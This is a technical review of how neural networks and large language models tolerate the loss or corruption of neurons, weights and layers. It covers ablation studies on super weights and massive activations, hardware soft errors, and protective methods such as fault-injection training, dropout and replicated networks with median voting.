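Segee and Carter's network is a good counterexample to the claim that spare neurons guarantee fault tolerance, but a single network cannot show that most over-provisioned networks are fragile. The evidence also comes from fewer independent sources than the number of papers suggests. Emmerson and Damper's papers continue work that goes back at least to *Fault tolerance and redundancy of neural nets* (Emmerson, Damper and colleagues, 1991), and the papers by Chiu and Mehrotra also form a single line of work.

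Small networks have the advantage that researchers can test them completely. Segee and Carter found the worst single fault in their larger network by testing only 180 damaged copies, and testing every pair of faults would have taken 16,110 copies.

Mehrotra and colleagues saw no reduction in the worst-case error as they added neurons. If training had spread the work evenly across the neurons, the error would have fallen a great deal, even in networks this small. The small size of the networks therefore doesn't explain the result, which is evidence about what backpropagation does with spare neurons on that task.

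Small networks are much less useful for studying the protection that comes from great width. The iris network had only ten hidden neurons, a tenth of the minimum layer width in the 2019 theory of random failures. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits suggest that ordinary training may spread the computation more evenly among neurons in wide networks on realistic tasks. It doesn't always, since Inception-v3 depended heavily on a few of its filters.

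## What experiments on deep networks and language models found

Segee and Carter tested networks by removing every weight in turn. Modern networks are too large for that, so researchers either remove components at random or search for the ones most likely to matter. Large networks usually survive moderate random losses, but removing a few carefully chosen components, sometimes a single weight, can make a language model produce gibberish.

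### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

An ablation curve plots a network's accuracy against the share of its neurons removed. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used these curves to compare networks that had learned real patterns with networks of the same size that had memorised their training examples. To force networks to memorise, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck". No pattern predicts a shuffled label, so a network can only learn it image by image.

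The researchers trained three kinds of image classifier: a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer convolutional network for ImageNet. Without retraining, they set more and more neurons to zero in random order, and repeated this for ten different orders. In the convolutional networks, they removed whole filters, and only from the last three layers.

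All the networks started with nearly perfect accuracy on their training examples. As neurons were removed, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than those trained on unshuffled labels, although more shuffling didn't always make accuracy fall faster.

Morcos and colleagues attribute this to how much of its capacity each network uses. A network can classify thousands of images by learning a single pattern, such as the shape of a 7, but it has to memorize shuffled labels one by one. Memorizing them all takes more of its neurons, so a random loss is more likely to remove one it needs. Shuffling the labels therefore raises the minimal size, N_min(ε), so a network of the same total size has fewer spare neurons.

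They also trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the examples and the size of the training steps. The five that did best on new images withstood random loss of neurons better than the five that did worst. All 200 had the same size and task, and hence the same number of spare neurons, so the difference must lie in how training had used them. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve correlated at 0.91 with accuracy on new images.

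These curves measure average tolerance, so they can hide a critical neuron like the one in network B. It is also hard to guess which neurons are critical. In the MNIST networks, Morcos and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.095) between how selectively a neuron responds to one class of image and how much damage removing it causes. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was negative (−0.43).

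### Deleting whole layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed much larger parts. They deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and four Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion. A deleted transformer layer adds nothing to the running total, which passes on unchanged. In a separate test, they swapped neighbouring layers. They ran the damaged models on a million tokens of text without retraining them.

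The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. This range evidently excludes deletion of the first layer, which was catastrophic in every model, whatever its size. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer converts each token into the form that later layers use, and that without it those layers receive input unlike any in training. Deletion did the least harm in the middle layers, and swapping two of these did less harm than deleting one.

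Lad and colleagues suggest that models can tolerate the loss of a layer partly because of the shortcuts around each layer. Information can reach the output along many paths, and deleting a layer breaks only the paths that run through it. Self-repair by later layers may also help.

A network can tolerate losing a whole layer and still be ruined by losing one neuron in it. In network C, large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so losing all 100 neurons changes the output by 1, while losing a single neuron changes it by about 5. Surviving the loss of a layer is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence of tolerance than surviving the loss of a neuron, even though a layer of GPT-2 XL contains 6,400 MLP neurons as well as its attention heads. Surviving the loss of a layer also depends on the shortcuts, because in a plain feed-forward network it would cut the output off from the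 input.

### A single weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Llama-7B destroyed the model's ability to write text. They call this weight a super weight. For comparison, they removed 7,000 other large weights, some larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
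|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5.67 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 5.67 equally likely options. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, which here rose from 1.7 to 7.1.

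A super weight is a single connection that leads out of an MLP neuron, usually in an early layer. Yu and colleagues removed only the connection, but a crash of the neuron would silence all its outgoing connections, including that one, and would presumably do as much harm. Llama-7B has about 350,000 MLP neurons, so one random crash would almost certainly hit a different neuron. But as in network B, adding other neurons doesn't make that one less likely to crash.

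Yu and colleagues list between one and six super weights for each model they examined. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set weights from that list to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. To check that the choice of prompt hadn't produced the result, they tried 1,000 text samples on OLMo-1B, and the same nine weight positions caused the largest spikes of activity in every sample.

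They then tested five more models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, and found no measurable harm. They conclude that not all language models have the weakness, but the evidence doesn't support this. They removed the largest weights in these five models, whereas Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for spikes of activity. Since removing 7,000 large weights made little difference in Llama-7B, removing two of the largest from another model is a poor test of whether it has a super weight.

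### How so much comes to depend on one value

The super weight matters largely because it produces a massive activation, a number in the model's running total that is thousands of times larger than the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found up to four such numbers among about 40,000 in LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

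Setting these four activations to zero at the layer where they first appear made perplexity too large to compute and reduced average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. In LLaMA2-13B, setting two such activations to zero raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did not reduce performance.

A massive activation arises and takes effect in several steps:

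1. In an early layer, an MLP neuron gives an unusually large output at a particular token, often the first in the text. *House of Cards* (2024) traces the origin of massive activations to this stage of the MLP.
2. The super weight multiplies that output, and the product dominates one position in the running total.
3. The shortcuts carry this number through most of the remaining layers at almost the same size.
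4. Attention heads in those layers direct most of their attention to the token that holds it.

The last step gives the heads a default output. A head's attention to the available tokens must add up to 1, so it can't be zero everywhere, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. If the attention goes to a token whose content is almost the same for every input, the head adds an almost constant amount to the running total. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, the constants that ordinary neurons add to their totals. When a massive activation disappears, all the later heads that depended on it lose their default at once.

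Losing the massive activation accounts for only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B but restored the massive activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The super weight affects every token, not just the one with the massive activation. Without it, the model gave too much probability to very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

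*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the loss can be abrupt. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single number at the first token determines whether the next MLP produces massive activations. When this number was −2.5 or above, the first token received about 89% of the attention in the following layer. When it was −7.5 or below, the massive activations vanished and the first token's share fell to about 46%. The slope formula for random failures would not predict this drop because the curve is flat on either side of it.

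Attention does not require this dependence. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some changes to the attention mechanism greatly reduce both massive activations and the concentration of attention on the first token. One version shrank the massive activations but left some of the concentration, so the activations can't be its only cause.

### Random neurons and chosen neurons

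Several recent studies compare removing targeted whole neurons with removing random ones. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies a set of "keystone" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose removal makes the model collapse. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same kinds of module did only limited damage. Removing the neurons with the largest weights did more damage but didn't make the model collapse completely. The number of keystone neurons, their module type and the size of their weights therefore don't fully explain why they are critical.

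In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), silencing a small set of neurons caused a similar collapse in the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2-Instruct, but silencing only some of the set did not. Removing one neuron at a time would have missed the effect of losing the whole set, as it would with a pair of duplicate neurons. The paper concludes that this is the minimal set, but testing parts of one set can't rule out a smaller set made up of other neurons.

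The same neurons remained critical after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but fine-tuning can change how much damage a loss of neurons does. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) silenced the neurons that were most active on medical questions. With 1% of neurons silenced, models fine-tuned on medicine or on following instructions lost a smaller share of their performance than their base models did. Fine-tuning doesn't add neurons, so extra size can't explain the difference. Llama-3 models were also damaged more than Qwen2.5 models, which differ from them in both training and design.

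### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, in each of its expert layers, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, which makes it look heavily over-provisioned.

However, an idle expert is not necessarily a backup, because it may do different work for other tokens. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing very few experts made both Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason through mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1's large size, 671 billion parameters, did not prevent this. These "super experts" were the same for English, Chinese, mathematics and computer code.

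An expert crashing might do more harm than such a removal. If an experimenter takes an expert off the router's list, the router can choose another. But a standard router scores the experts from the token alone, so it would keep sending tokens to a crashed expert and get nothing back.

### Replacing an output by zero or by its average

A crash sets a neuron's output to zero, but many researchers instead replace the output with its average over many inputs. If a neuron's contribution to a plain sum has average m and variance v, setting it to zero causes a mean squared change of m² + v in the sum, while fixing it at its average causes a mean squared change of only v.

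Massive activations appear important when they are set to zero, but not when they are set to their averages. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B had an average of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so its squared mean m² is over 300 times its variance v. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to their averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. The model depends on these values being present but hardly uses the information in their variation.

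Replacing a neuron's output with its average is not always safer than setting it to zero. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that using the average did significantly more damage. One possible reason is that a ReLU neuron often outputs exactly 0. If a neuron outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, its average is 1, which is wrong for every input, while 0 is correct for most of them. Fixing hundreds of neurons at their averages therefore adds a false signal from each, even for an image that should activate none of them.

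A third method replaces a neuron's output with the value it takes on an input that has a different answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all three methods on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This one reduced accuracy most, because it pushes the model toward the wrong answer instead of only removing information. Any of the three may be useful for studying what a neuron contributes, but only the results from setting outputs to zero are direct evidence about tolerance to crashes.

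### How the measure changes the verdict

Subramanian and colleagues removed known super weights from five models, and the effects show how far results on two common measures can differ. ARC-Easy is a set of science questions with four possible answers each, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
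| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Damage raised OLMo-7B's perplexity far more than Phi-3-mini's but lowered its multiple-choice accuracy far less. This is because a multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank four given answers. If damage makes every answer thousands of times less likely, the right one may still rank first. Perplexity reflects the full loss of probability, and a model damaged this badly can't write sensible text.

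Yu and colleagues' average of 35% for the damaged Llama-7B also combines very different results from seven tests. On PIQA, which offers two answers, the model's score fell from 78.67% to 59.90%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage without offering any choices, it fell from 73.51% to 0.52%.

Long answers can reveal damage that next-token loss misses. When researchers measure next-token loss, the model's input before each prediction is always correct text. When the model generates an answer, its input includes its own earlier words, so one mistake can lead to others. If a damaged model picks the same token as the intact one 95% of the time, independently at each position, the chance that it produces the same 100 tokens is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The new text may be just as good, but a test of single predictions can't show whether it is.

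*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) finds that pruned language models tend to get stuck repeating the same words or phrases. Fine-tuning recovered some of their knowledge but did not solve this problem. The repetition usually began suddenly, and replacing a few tokens at the start of a loop was often enough to avoid it. *PIP* (2025) gives examples of long answers from its pruned models, which it describes as comparable to the originals. Examples are weaker evidence than a measured rate of repetition, but both findings could be right because the two papers use different pruning methods.

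How well a network tolerates the loss of neurons also depends on the task. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) cites an experiment by Alexos and colleagues in which language models lost mathematical reasoning before language as more neurons were switched off. A damaged model may therefore still write fluently when it can no longer solve math problems, so testing only its fluency would overstate its robustness.

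### Hardware faults during use

Hardware studies of language models mostly concern soft errors, temporary faults in which a stored or calculated bit flips, for example because of radiation or low voltage. These are usually closer to Byzantine failures than to crashes. A flipped bit can make a value enormous or turn a number such as 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), the code for an invalid result.

NaN is especially destructive because almost any calculation that includes it also gives NaN. If a neuron outputs NaN, even an outgoing weight of zero doesn't block it, since zero times NaN is NaN. Layer normalisation then spreads it to every entry in that token's running total, and attention spreads it to later tokens. A neuron can therefore destroy the whole output this way even if its crash would have no effect.

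Researchers disagree about which faults to study. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes that error-correcting codes protect memory, and studies faults in calculations. It excludes permanent faults because they are relatively easy to detect. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) instead flips bits in the stored parameters, on the grounds that such errors are common in industrial use. It warns that they may cause incoherent text, a gradual drift in meaning or a sudden breakdown. Neither experiment directly tests neuron loss, because the lasting loss of a neuron is most like a permanent fault, which *ReaLM* excludes.

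*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injects several fault patterns at different stages of a model's calculation and across different tasks. The variety is needed because a fault's effect can depend on when it occurs. For example, an error that occurs while the model reads the prompt can affect every word of the answer, but an error at the last word can affect only that word.

Larger models are more exposed to soft errors. If one stored bit in 10 billion flips, a model with 1 billion 16-bit weights has 1.6 flipped bits on average, and one with 7 billion has about 11. The larger model must withstand seven times as many errors to be equally reliable.

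### Does tolerance rise with size?

Few of these experiments vary a model's size while holding its training and architecture constant. The best evidence comes from model families in which one developer trained all the models in similar ways.

Larger language models have been little better at withstanding the loss of their most important weights or activations. Yu and colleagues list one super weight for Llama-7B, two for Llama-13B and three for Llama-30B. If removing all three ruins Llama-30B, it tolerates the loss of at most two weights in the worst case, compared with none for Llama-7B, which has less than a quarter as many weights. In the LLaMA2 family, removing four massive activations ruined the 7-billion-parameter model, and removing two ruined the 13-billion-parameter one.

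OLMo-7B kept most of its ARC-Easy accuracy after two super weights were removed, while OLMo-1B fell almost to guessing, although both models collapsed by perplexity. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the larger model's capacity, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are at least as large and also fell to guessing. The comparison between the OLMo models may also be unequal. Yu and colleagues list two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, so removing two would take all of them from the smaller model but only half from the larger one.

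Removing one layer from each model can also mislead, because one layer is 8% of the depth of GPT-2 small but only 2% of the depth of GPT-2 XL. A fair comparison would remove the same share of each model. *PIP* provides roughly this comparison for OPT, a family of language models from Meta, by removing shares that correspond to whole layers.

| Model | Layers | Perplexity when intact | 12.5% removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
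|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 32 | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

At the deepest cut, perplexity rose to 5.8 times its original value in the smallest model, 2.9 times in the middle one and 2.7 times in the largest. At the lightest cut, perplexity rose slightly more in the middle model than in the smallest. These figures come from pruning, which keeps the most important layers, so they don't show the effect of random losses.

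The two larger OPT models have the same number of layers, so they differ mainly in width. Going from 2.7 to 6.7 billion parameters helped modestly at every cut. This gain may come from the larger model having fewer training tokens per parameter rather than from spare neurons. Meta trained both models on the same collection of text, so the larger one probably had a lower ratio, and Kumar and colleagues found that models with a lower ratio degrade less when their weights are rounded.

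## Training and design methods that make spare neurons protective

Ordinary training measures only the error of the intact network, so nothing in it directly favours weights that spread the work over many neurons. Suppose that the neurons of a single layer contribute s_1 to s_N to the output and that the target is t. With squared error, a common measure, the loss on one input is

loss = (t − S)², where S = s_1 + … + s_N

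The training loss depends only on the sum of the neurons' contributions. Networks A, B and C from earlier sections all output 1, although A's 100 neurons contribute equally, one neuron produces the whole output in B, and large contributions nearly cancel in C. If the target is 1, all three have zero loss, so training that happens to reach B or C has no error left to correct.

Many designers add weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. *Special Session* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fault-tolerant deep learning, lists it among the defences against faults because outputs are usually most sensitive to large weights. Weight decay penalizes C heavily, but it may penalize A and B equally. Suppose that each ReLU neuron receives an input of 1 through a weight v and has an outgoing weight w, so that it contributes v·w. The smallest penalty for one neuron contributing 1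 is 1² + 1² = 2, when v = w = 1. The smallest penalty for one contributing 0.01 is 0.02, when v = w = 0.1, so 100 such neurons also have a total penalty of 2.

### Injecting faults during training

Sequin and Clay (1990) suggested exposing a network to faults during training. At each step, the procedure disables one or more randomly chosen hidden neurons, measures the damaged network's error, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It then restores the neurons and picks others for the next step.

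This changes what training minimises. If each neuron is off with probability p, independently of the others, the average loss becomes

average loss = (t − (1 − p)·S)² + p·(1 − p)·(s_1² + … + s_N²)

For a given total S, the sum of squares is smallest when all the contributions are equal. With p = 1% and a target of 1, C's average loss is about 25, compared with the earlier figures of 0.01 for B and 0.0002 for A. Reducing the loss now means moving towards A.

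The formula also shows why such training and extra neurons are both needed. If S is 1, the sum of squares can't fall below 1/N, which is 0.1 for ten neurons and 0.01 for 100. Widening the layer lowers this minimum, but the sum of squares for a network like B stays at 1 however wide the layer is.

In a classifier, spare neurons can work like the extra digits of an error-correcting code. For example, a network that reports which one of eight inputs is on can represent each input by a different pattern of on and off hidden neurons. Three neurons are enough for eight patterns, but some of these differ in only one neuron, and a fault there makes them identical. With enough extra neurons, any two patterns can differ in at least five places, so a pattern with two wrong neurons is still closest to the correct one. Experiments on this task, with 30 hidden neurons and fault probabilities of up to 30%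 during training, supported Sequin and Clay's claim that training with faults makes networks more robust.

How much training with faults helps seems to depend on the type of network. In *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, Segee and Carter studied multilayer perceptrons, the ordinary feed-forward networks of this literature, and radial basis function networks, whose neurons each respond to inputs near a particular point. They found that random, intermittent faults during training could improve tolerance dramatically. Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, describe the gain for multilayer perceptrons as only marginal.

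### Covering every single loss

Random fault injection may seldom disable the neuron that matters most. Arad and El-Amawy (1994), in *Robust fault tolerant training of feedforward neural networks*, therefore accounted for every possible fault of a single hidden neuron at each weight update. In their simulations, this produced a very robust internal representation. But the computation per update grows with the size of the network. With 500 hidden neurons, a direct implementation runs the network 501 times for every example, once intact and once with each neuron removed. Covering every pair of losses would take another 124,750 runs.

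In *Maximally fault tolerant neural networks*, Neti, Schneider and Young (1992) modelled how the auditory system locates a sound from the way the outer ear filters it. They looked for weights that minimised the intact network's error while limiting the harm that losing any one hidden neuron could do. The networks that met this limit performed better on new inputs than networks trained with unconstrained backpropagation.

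Deodhare, Vidyasagar and Sathiya Keethi (1998), in *Synthesis of fault-tolerant feedforward neural networks using minimax optimization*, treated the loss of one neuron as a minimax problem, in which training reduces the largest of several errors instead of their average. If each of 100 neurons in a layer contributes 0.01 towards a target of 1, losing any one causes an error of 0.01. The best equal contribution by the minimax criterion is about 0.01005, which makes the intact output 1.005 and the output after the loss of any one neuron 0.995. This halves the largest error to 0.005, but the intact network is no longer exactly right.

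Both approaches aim to limit the damage from the worst single-neuron loss, which is a stricter goal than keeping the average damage low. Neither guarantees robustness to losing two neurons at once, and the condition can be checked only on the training inputs.

### Dropout

Dropout is nearly the same procedure as injecting random crashes, though its inventors wanted to stop networks from fitting noise in the training data. It uses much higher rates, often 50% in a hidden layer, whereas a hardware designer might expect one neuron in a thousand to fail. After training, the standard version multiplies each neuron's outgoing weights by the probability that the neuron was kept on during training, so that the summed inputs to each neuron in the intact network match, on average, those in training.

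With this rescaling, the penalty on uneven contributions is p/(1 − p) times the sum of squares. The factor is 1 for p = 50% and about 0.01 for p = 1%, so 50% dropout favours even sharing about 100 times as strongly as training at a realistic fault rate of 1% would.

In the earlier test on handwritten digits with 5% crashes, El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that a little dropout helped, but raising the rate beyond about 3% made no visible difference. The benefit was clearest in the size of the output error. Ranking the networks by error after crashes put only 5.6% of pairs in a different order from ranking them by dropout rate. Ranking by accuracy after crashes put 18% to 20% of pairs out of order, presumably because a moderate error in a classifier's scores may not change its answer.

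*Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks* (Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2021) tested dropout in simulations of two spiking networks, one that recognised handwritten digits recorded by a motion-sensitive camera and one that recognised hand and arm gestures. The researchers made one neuron fail at a time. Without dropout, a dead neuron could reduce accuracy only if it was in the last hidden layer or the output layer. Dropout made dead neurons harmless in all the hidden layers. It also raised the intact networks' accuracy from 98.08% to 98.31% on the digits and from 82.2% to 87.88% on the gestures.

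Spyrou and colleagues then killed increasing shares of the neurons in the last hidden layer, which they considered the most critical. The digit network trained with dropout lost no accuracy until more than 40% of this layer's 50 neurons were dead. The gesture network was still above 80% accuracy with 102 of its 512 neurons dead, a drop of up to eight points from when it was intact. Dropout added no neurons to either network, so the improvement came from how training used the existing ones. The researchers attribute it to dropout making the neurons more equal in importance.

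These tests did not measure the worst case, and dropout protected only against neurons falling silent. When neurons fired constantly instead, dropout sometimes made the damage worse, as in the last hidden layer of the gesture network. This may be because dropout also made activity sparser, and a neuron stuck on does more harm if it would normally have been quiet.

Clay and Sequin reduced the effect of stuck neurons by using many more hidden neurons and limiting how much each can contribute. If every neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and no outgoing weight exceeds 0.01, then a neuron stuck at either extreme changes the output by at most 0.01. The layer needs at least 100 neurons to produce an output of 1 under this limit.

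Spyrou and colleagues instead proposed circuits that switch off neurons stuck firing, which turns a dangerous fault into a harmless one. A small counter records how many times a neuron fires between incoming spikes. A healthy neuron needs several incoming spikes to fire once, so a neuron that fires eight times without input is stuck. One extra transistor then switches it off, and training with dropout has already prepared the network to work without it.

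Such methods do not protect the output layer, where each category has a single neuron and the network cannot report a category if its neuron dies. Spyrou and colleagues triplicated these neurons and added a majority vote. This added little overhead because the output layer held only 0.57% of the neurons in the digit network and 0.04% in the gesture network.

### A penalty instead of random faults

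Since the effect of random crashes on a simple layer is to penalise uneven contributions, one can also add such a penalty to the loss directly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues derived a regulariser, a set of extra terms in the loss, from their theorem on the variance of crash errors:

new loss = L + λ·Σ(y_i·g_i)² + μ·(W_max/W_min)² + ψ·smooth(W) + ν·‖W‖

L is the ordinary loss, y_i is the output of neuron i, and g_i is the rate at which the loss changes with that output. The Greek letters set the strength of each term.

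| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| λ | The squared effect of each neuron's crash on the loss, estimated from slopes | Reduces the variance of the damage |
| μ | A large ratio between the greatest and smallest total weight of any neuron in the layer | Prevents a few neurons from dominating |
| ψ | Differences between the weights of neighbouring neurons | Brings the network closer to the continuous limit that the theorem assumes |
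| ν | The largest total of absolute weights into any neuron | Limits how much a layer can magnify errors |

The λ term has no effect when the network already fits its examples exactly. In the single-layer case with squared error, it equals 4·(t − S)² times the sum of squared contributions, so it is zero for A, B and C whenever the output is exactly right. Dropout's penalty does not vanish in that case, because it comes from the error of damaged networks. The μ term still penalizes B, whose idle neurons have no outgoing weight.

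El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that a network trained with the variance penalty was about as resilient as one trained with dropout, though they give no figure for the difference. If resilience is the only aim, the result favours dropout, which is simpler and has fewer settings to tune. The full regulariser is more useful to a designer who wants a proof, because its smoothing term helps a network meet the theorem's conditions. However, smoothing reduced accuracy on handwritten digits.

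Liu and colleagues describe a related method by Schorn and colleagues for image networks. The method calculates how sensitive the output is to each channel of a layer, rescales the weights to make the sensitivities more equal, trains the network a little further, and repeats. If no part of the network is especially critical, the hardware doesn't need to give any part special protection.

### Copying the hidden neurons

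Phatak and Koren copied the hidden neurons of a trained network instead of changing how it was trained. The copies form several identical groups that feed the same output neurons, and each output neuron sums the groups' contributions. An output is correct if its sum has the correct sign.

Suppose that each sound group contributes 2 towards the right answer and that a fault can turn one group's contribution into −7. Four groups are not enough, because the total is then 3 × 2 − 7 = −1. Five give 4 × 2 − 7 = 1. In general, if a sound group contributes q and a faulty one −f, the network needs g groups such that

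(g − 1)·q > f

Phatak and Koren proved that covering every possible single fault requires at least triple redundancy. In their fault model, a part is permanently stuck at a fixed value, and this includes weights stuck at their positive or negative extreme. Two groups are not enough because the formula's condition then becomes q > f, which fails if a faulty group can push towards the wrong answer at least as hard as a sound group pushes towards the right one.

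This can happen even in a group with one neuron. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the group multiplies this output by an outgoing weight of 4 and adds a bias of −2, so it contributes 2 for "yes" or −2 for "no". If the neuron crashes when the answer is "yes", its group contributes −2, and a network with two groups gives a total of 0, which is neither answer. Three groups are enough to tolerate that fault. If the weight instead sticks at −4, the group contributes −6, and the network needs five groups.

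The bound doesn't apply in the same way to a network whose neurons already duplicate one another, such as network A, whose neurons are in effect 100 copies of one neuron. If one of A's weights sticks at −0.01 instead of 0.01, the output drops from 1 to 0.98, which still has the right sign by a wide margin.

In Phatak and Koren's simulations, complete tolerance usually took far more than three groups. They concluded that for most networks, a majority vote among three copies achieved it better. A vote limits the damage from a faulty copy because that copy gets only one vote, however wrong its output is, whereas a sum includes its full error.

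The results for partial tolerance, the share of single faults that a network withstands, were more encouraging. Networks already had a good deal of it before any replication, and the first replication improved it more than any later one. For example, suppose a sound group contributes 2 and various faults change that to −1, −3 or −7. One extra group is enough to cover the first fault, but the last needs four.

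El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that copying every neuron is wasteful when only some are critical. In an earlier example, one neuron had an outgoing weight of 0.05 and 99 had weights of 0.001. Making 50 copies of every neuron gives 5,000 neurons, none with a weight above 0.001. Replacing only the neuron with the large weight with 50 copies gives the same maximum weight with 149 neurons. In both cases, the worst-case theorem guarantees that the network can tolerate 60 crashes instead of one. The rebuilt iris network of Mehrotra and colleagues used the same idea. Liu and colleagues list newer versions, including one that triplicates only a network's most vulnerable layers.

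The same reasoning applies to dividing neurons between layers. In the theory of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, layer l adds C_l·p_l/n_l to the variance of the error, where n_l is the layer's width, p_l is its crash probability and C_l depends on the function. For a fixed total number of neurons, the variance is lowest when each width is proportional to √(C_l·p_l), so a layer whose C·p is four times another's should get twice as many neurons. One very narrow layer can make the total variance large even if all the others are wide.

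### Averages and medians

A designer who copies whole networks must decide how to combine their outputs. For example, a designer might average the outputs of 20 copies of network B, where each copy has a 1% chance that its one working neuron crashes and the allowed error is 0.05. Each failed copy lowers the average by 0.05, so the average is out of range if two or more copies fail. The probability of that is 1.7%, slightly worse than the 1% for a single copy. The median, the middle value when the outputs are in order, is wrong only if at least ten copies fail, which has a probability of about 2 in 10^15.

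The median also withstands copies that output extreme values. If four copies output 1 and a fifth outputs 101, the average is 21 and the median is 1. But if every copy has a small, independent random error, the average is usually more accurate.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the median as the last step of an automatic design procedure. The procedure trains a network with the regulariser, then widens it or strengthens the penalties until Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that crashes push the error past the limit less than a third of the time. It then calculates how many copies the median needs. If the average error from crashes is above the limit, the procedure reports failure, since copying can't remove an error that all the copies tend to share.

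For handwritten digits, the target was at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that neuron crashes would add more than 0.009 to the error. The procedure returned 20 copies of a network with 500 hidden neurons, for a total of 10,000 hidden neurons.

The supplement chooses the number of copies using an incorrect bound. It bounds the chance of a bad median by (1/3)^(R/2) for R copies, which is about 2 in 100,000 for 20 copies. This is the chance that ten particular copies all fail, but any ten failures can make the median bad, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten copies from 20. If each copy really fails a third of the time, the median of 20 is bad about 9% of the time. A correct bound for that failure rate is (8/9)^(R/2), which requires 196 copies.

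The 20-copy design would still meet its target if each copy failed no more than about 10% of the time, which may be the case because Chebyshev's inequality often greatly overstates the risk. The main claim also holds, since the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the required reliability, so squaring a small failure probability only doubles the number. A guarantee for the average based on variance alone would need about 33,000 copies to reduce the failure probability from one in three to one in 100,000.

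Both methods assume that the copies fail independently, and the part that computes the vote or median must be reliable. The copies don't have to be identical. Liu and colleagues describe a design in which several different small networks vote. Together they can match the accuracy of one large network with far fewer resources than three copies of it would need.

### What the protection costs

The most obvious drawback of making three copies is that it triples the circuitry. In *Concurrent diagnosis in digital implementations of neural networks*, Demidenko and Piuri (2002) object that even comparing duplicate outputs would take too much silicon area. They propose instead to detect a faulty neuron with little extra hardware and switch a spare into its place.

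One of their detection methods multiplies the numbers in a calculation by 3. Sums of these numbers are also multiples of 3, but an error in a single bit changes a number by a power of two, so the result is no longer divisible by 3. Because 0 is divisible by 3, this check alone would miss a crashed neuron that outputs 0. An extended version adds a constant to each number, so 0 is no longer a valid value. B's 99 idle neurons offer no protection by themselves, but any of them could replace the working one if the hardware can detect the crash and load the right weights.

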